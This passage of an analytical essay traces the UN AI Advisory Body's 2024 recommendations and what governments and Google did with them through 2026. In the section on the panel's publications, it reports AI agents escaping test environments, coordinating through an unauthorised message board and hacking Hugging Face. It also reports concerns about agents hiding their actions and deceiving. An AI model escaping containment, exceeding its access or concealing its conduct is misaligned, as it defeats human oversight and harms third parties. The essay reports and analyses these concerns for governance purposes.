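The members cited feedback that nobody had yet made the case for enforcement powers, and added that governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. The first reason is a little circular, because the terms of reference had invited these same members to work out what such an agency might do. The second was probably decisive, because the members wanted proposals the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

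They also doubted that older institutions were good models. Countries accept the IAEA's inspections in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Nuclear weapons need particular materials, which states mostly control, and they are expensive to build and hard to hide. The members expected AI weapons to be neither expensive nor hard to hide, and they noted that companies as well as states hold the most powerful AI capabilities.

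This is a fair point about AI in general but a weaker one about the most advanced models. The members note in a footnote that the most advanced systems are getting more expensive and are arguably the most important to control. Inspectors might find it easier to track a few enormous data centres than to track every program that could be misused.

CERN had been the interim report's model for sharing resources, but the members thought AI research needed to be more spread out than experimental physics. They instead applied the idea to their capacity network, which they called a "distributed-CERN".

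The members did list what an international AI agency might do one day, including setting safety standards, investigating incidents and checking that states kept their obligations. They gave no timetable. Instead they named three developments that could justify reconsidering:

- the prospect that someone will develop AI systems that people cannot control or contain;
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state;
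- signs of "superintelligence", which they did not define and did not see in the AI of 2024.

Nobody has the job of deciding when the world has crossed one of these thresholds. The first has arguably been crossed already, since the members write elsewhere that no one understands AI well enough to fully control its outputs. The second would apply only after the systems were in use.

The members warned that AI is so fast, autonomous and opaque that if governments wait for a threat to emerge, "any response will come too late". They wanted the scientific panel and the policy dialogue to monitor for threats. That could give governments earlier warning, but they would still have to negotiate an agency from the beginning, which could be slow. In arms control, the members' own example, it took from 1899 to 1993 to get from the first Hague Convention to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The members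 could have asked governments to draft an agency's powers in advance and leave them unused, which would have shortened the delay. But an unpopular proposal might have turned governments against the panel and the dialogue as well.

The final report was again a majority consensus, which no member had to endorse in full. Jimena Viveros Álvarez, an international lawyer and one of the members, said in an interview for Silicon Republic's *UN AI body* on the day of publication that "plans for such an organisation should continue to be discussed". The report should not be read as Manyika's personal view either. His remark at Davos about copying other institutions fits the decision not to recommend an agency, but there too he was reporting what most members felt. His article with Artigas does not mention an agency, even to explain that decision. The omission was convenient for Manyika, because Google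 would have been one of the first companies such an agency wanted to inspect, but Artigas, a former government official, signed the same article.

### Too weak, or too broad

In *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's "Governing AI for Humanity"*, Timcke (2024) found the final report commendable but too timid. Timcke, who works at the Cape Town think tank Research ICT Africa, wanted the members to say which kinds of AI development governments should discourage, and to pay more attention to who owns the data centres and which laws apply to them. He thought they said less about concentrated power than they had in the interim report, and that redistribution remained a distant prospect. He also called it a significant error to set weapons aside.

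He is only partly right about weapons. The members wrote that AI should not make decisions to kill, and they urged states to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. But they put this in a text box, outside the seven recommendations, and wanted the AI office to focus on civilian uses.

Kaye's complaint about power is stronger. The global fund would redistribute only what donors chose to give, and the members put its cost at less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023. They did now mention competition law, which he had found missing from the interim report, but only as a possible subject for a workshop. They otherwise left it to national and regional authorities.

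Zena Assaad, an engineering lecturer at the Australian National University, had nearly the opposite complaint in an article that Asia Times republished. She called the final report a small step forward but thought it treated very different technologies as one. She objected to the claim that nobody fully understands AI's inner workings, because engineers understand many AI systems well. The claim is reasonable for large language models, but Assaad is right that it does not hold for all AI. A rule for chatbots may also be useless for facial recognition, and the recommendations leave nearly all such detail to later talks.

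Assaad also worried that members from industry might favour commercial interests, and she thought the exaggerated claim about AI's mystery cast doubt on the technical knowledge they were supposed to bring. Her list of their organisations includes Microsoft, Sony and OpenAI but leaves out Google, where co-chair Manyika was an executive.

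## What governments and Google did next, September 2024 to 2026

Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body released its final report. In it they committed themselves to the first two of the seven recommendations: a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel would assess AI's impact, risks and opportunities and draw on existing research networks, according to the text in ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*. (The ITU is the UN's telecommunications agency.)

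Three days is too short for the final report to have caused this. Diplomats had been negotiating the Compact since the spring, and by July 2024 their drafts already contained both bodies. The interim report is more likely to have influenced them. The Compact's first draft, released in April 2024 and reproduced in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, warns that "the misuse and missed use of digital technologies harms all of us". "Missed uses" was a recurring idea in the interim report. But Amandeep Singh Gill's office supported both the Advisory Body and the Compact negotiations, so the phrase could have passed from either one to the other. France and Canada had also proposed a panel modelled on the IPCC in 2018, before the Advisory Body existed.

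The Advisory Body's members probably helped to turn the existing idea of a panel into a commitment, and they had more influence on the details, which governments left for later. On the website of the UN's information centre in Washington, Minkara calls the panel "the direct product" of an Advisory Body recommendation, which overstates the body's influence.

### The 2025 resolution

Governments began work on those details in January 2025, with Spain and Costa Rica leading the talks. They had gone through a draft five times by mid-May, according to the timeline in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. The UN General Assembly adopted the result without a vote on 26 August 2025.

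The table compares the Advisory Body's proposals with what governments agreed in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| | Advisory Body, 2024 | General Assembly, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 30 to 50 | 40 |
| First term | Three to five years | Three years |
| Selection | Nominations by governments and by the experts themselves | Open call; the Secretary-General recommends a list and the Assembly appoints it |
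| Shorter papers | Quarterly digests, and reports on new risks | Thematic briefs when the panel thinks them necessary |
| Dialogue meetings | Two a year | One a year, for up to two days |
| AI incidents | Governments may report them at the dialogue | Not on the list of topics |
| Support | A new AI office | Existing UN staff and budgets |

The panel is close to what the Advisory Body wanted, but it is stricter about conflicts of interest than the Advisory Body itself was. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts before they are nominated, and members must keep doing so after their appointment. No more than two members can share an employer or a nationality.

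Governments cut more from the Dialogue. They halved the number of meetings and left out the exchange of information about incidents, which was probably the most practical thing the Advisory Body had wanted it to do. They also restricted both the Dialogue and the panel to non-military AI. The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so its members can describe a danger but cannot tell governments which law to pass. The Assembly also gave them no right to demand information from companies.

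Developing countries had wanted more. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but still regarded help with building AI capacity as a core priority, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, cared more about the panel's scientific independence.

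### The vote on the panel

More than 2,600 people applied or were put forward for the 40 seats, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Guterres sent his list to the Assembly, which would normally have approved it without a vote, but the United States asked for one. On 12 February 2026, 117 states voted for the list, the United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Newsday reported that Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour.

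The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. In 2024, the Biden administration had called new UN panels premature. The US now objected on principle, although it had let the resolution pass six months earlier. Ukraine's reason was much narrower. It supported the panel but thought the expert Russia had nominated was too close to Russian state institutions, including a state-owned bank.

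Of the UN's 193 members, 72 did not vote, so the result was less lopsided than it looks. The American vote matters more than a single vote normally would, because many of the companies the panel needs to understand are American. The British delegate asked the panel's members to agree on rules for writing reports and handling disagreements, and to publish them. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated for developing countries on AI at the UN, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that such panels lose authority unless governments find them politically legitimate and scientists find them credible.

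### What the panel has published

The members chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, as co-chairs. The members first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, after about three months of work.

The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns mainly that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need scientific evidence to regulate AI well but may find that it is too late to act once the evidence is clear. The Advisory Body had made almost the same argument for having somebody watch for threats.

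Bengio went further in a statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), saying that there was growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI and that science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm. Ressa said the forces driving AI forward were "not the forces that will deliver its benefits". Both co-chairs were speaking in their own words, not quoting a statement by the full 40-member panel.

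The second publication was a better test of whether the panel could be useful quickly. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The panel published a brief on the case on 21 September, as heads of government were arriving in New York. The Advisory Body had asked for this kind of report on new risks.

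The simplest lesson in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel's members are more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Better security at the test site would not fix that. The members do not predict a severe loss of control, but they refuse to treat their uncertainty as a sign of safety.

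Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, pointed to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, where people already manage dangerous systems through incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. She thought AI would need new safeguards as well. Governments had left incident reports off the Dialogue's list of topics a year earlier.

### The first Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people came, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Only 75 UN members had joined any of the seven initiatives that the Advisory Body checked, so at least 80 of the 118 that had joined none must have sent someone to Geneva. That is real progress on the representation gap, though attending a meeting is easier than influencing its outcome.

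What came out of it was a summary by the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The Estonian, Rein Tammsaar, had hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", the ITU reported, a reference to the 1945 conference that founded the UN. The summary is much more modest. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI could do a great deal for development if countries weigh its risks and build real capacity to use it.
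- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still decide which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Hardly any government would have opposed these statements in 2023. The co-chairs also admitted that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The Advisory Body had tried to postpone the question of institutional forms by discussing functions first.

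The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, have a harder task. When it meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, they must get governments to agree on "common understandings" about their priorities. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when the Assembly can also decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue on their present terms.

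Meanwhile, governments have taken some of the more urgent AI issues elsewhere. On 23 September 2026, France brought the risks of the most advanced AI models to the Security Council, in the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety of such systems. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said there that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The United States still reached a narrow deal on AI incidents with China, the other leading AI power, on a subject that the Advisory Body had wanted to bring before all countries.

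### The other five recommendations

Governments have done less with the rest of the list, especially the parts that cost money.

The global fund has the clearest link to the Advisory Body, because the Compact mentions it by name. Governments asked Guterres to work out voluntary ways of paying for AI capacity in poorer countries and to take the proposed fund into account. In the 2025 resolution, the Assembly only encouraged states, companies and foundations to support the panel and the Dialogue, for example by paying for delegates' travel. At an AI summit in India in February 2026, Guterres was still appealing for a fund, with a target of $3 billion.

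The resolution does not create the capacity development network either. Governments put capacity development on the Dialogue's agenda, aiming to use "existing" UN and other mechanisms, and encouraged UN agencies to help within the budgets they already had. The Geneva summary still called for sustained investment in computing power, data and skills, so whatever the agencies had done by then had not met the need.

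The standards exchange got further. In July 2025 three international standards bodies, the ITU, ISO and the IEC, opened the AI Standards Exchange Database, a searchable collection of existing standards. This covers the proposed register, which was the easiest part to build because the organisations already had the standards and needed no treaty or new fund. Agreeing on what a word such as "fairness" should mean in those standards is much harder.

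In the Compact, governments asked the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development to set up a working group on data governance. The group was to report to the Assembly by the session that opened in September 2026. Its subject is broader than what the Advisory Body wanted, which was rules and model contracts for the data that companies use to train AI. The working group could lead to such a framework.

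In January 2025, Gill's office as envoy became the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which he still leads. It is not quite the office the Advisory Body proposed, because it covers digital policy as a whole. But the Advisory Body had asked for a small office that drew on existing resources, and this one inherited an existing staff, so it is a reasonable substitute. The UN might well have made the change without the final report.

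### The thresholds in late 2026

The Advisory Body's first threshold for reconsidering an international AI agency was the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control or contain. The case that the world has reached it is much stronger than in 2024, because OpenAI's agents escaped containment and the panel found that stopping them gave no assurance that people could reliably control such agents, even today. The incident did not meet the second threshold, systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, since the panel could name OpenAI. The third, signs of "superintelligence", is hard to check because the members never defined the word. On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on states to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's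 Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham asked for an agreement on principles, which is far less than an agency with inspectors. Neither he nor the panel, when it announced its brief, said that the world had crossed one of the Advisory Body's thresholds. It is unclear whether any government or UN body has formally said so.

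### Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance

On 4 February 2025, less than five months after the final report, Manyika and Demis Hassabis announced new AI principles for Google in a post on the company's blog, *Responsible AI*. The new principles omitted Google's earlier promises not to build weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms. Those promises dated from 2018, when employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage.

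Manyika and Hassabis gave two general reasons. The first was that AI had grown from a niche research subject into a technology that billions of people use. The second was the global competition for leadership in AI. They believed that "democracies should lead", and they wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. They did not explain why either reason required Google to drop these particular promises, though the second suggests an answer, since a company that refuses to work on weapons can give an army only limited help.

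Google now says it will develop AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. It also promises appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. This still rules out some uses, but it is a weaker commitment than the old text, under which an outsider could ask whether a product was a weapon. Google now weighs the benefits and risks itself, even when it might want the contract.

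Margaret Mitchell, who had criticised Google over the Bengali claim in 2023, told Bloomberg that the company would probably now work directly on technology that can kill people. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch said Google had abandoned red lines it had set for itself, and that this showed why voluntary principles are no substitute for binding law. But Andrew Ng, who had founded the Google Brain team, said he was glad of the change because American companies should be willing to help their own country's soldiers.

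Bacciarelli's argument is close to one that Manyika reported at Davos in January 2024, when he said that the Advisory Body thought companies' voluntary commitments were not enough. A year later, Manyika announced the end of one such commitment.

The change does not flatly contradict the final report. In its text box on military AI, the UN AI Advisory Body did not ask companies to stay out of defence. Its members wanted states to require legal and technical reviews from weapons manufacturers, and asked industry only to "consider mechanisms" against malicious or unintended military uses. A company could do all of that and still sell AI to an army. But they also thought it essential to draw clear red lines, including one against relying on AI to select and attack targets autonomously. Google's new principles have no equivalent. They promise "appropriate" human oversight, but whether that rules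 out autonomous targeting depends on what Google considers appropriate.

The two texts differ more in worldview. The Advisory Body called it an "illusion" that any one state or group of states could control AI, while Manyika and Hassabis wrote about a race that one group of countries should win. Somebody could hold both views, since leading the development of a technology is different from controlling it. The sentence about the race would still have been awkward for a UN co-chair to sign, but Manyika no longer held that role. He signed the post as a Google executive, so it shows what he was willing to defend in public, but not whether he had pushed for the change.

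Manyika still runs Google Research and Google Labs. In 2026 he joined the AI for Good Global Commission. The commission shares its name with the ITU's annual AI for Good summit in Geneva, where governments had chosen to hold the first Dialogue.
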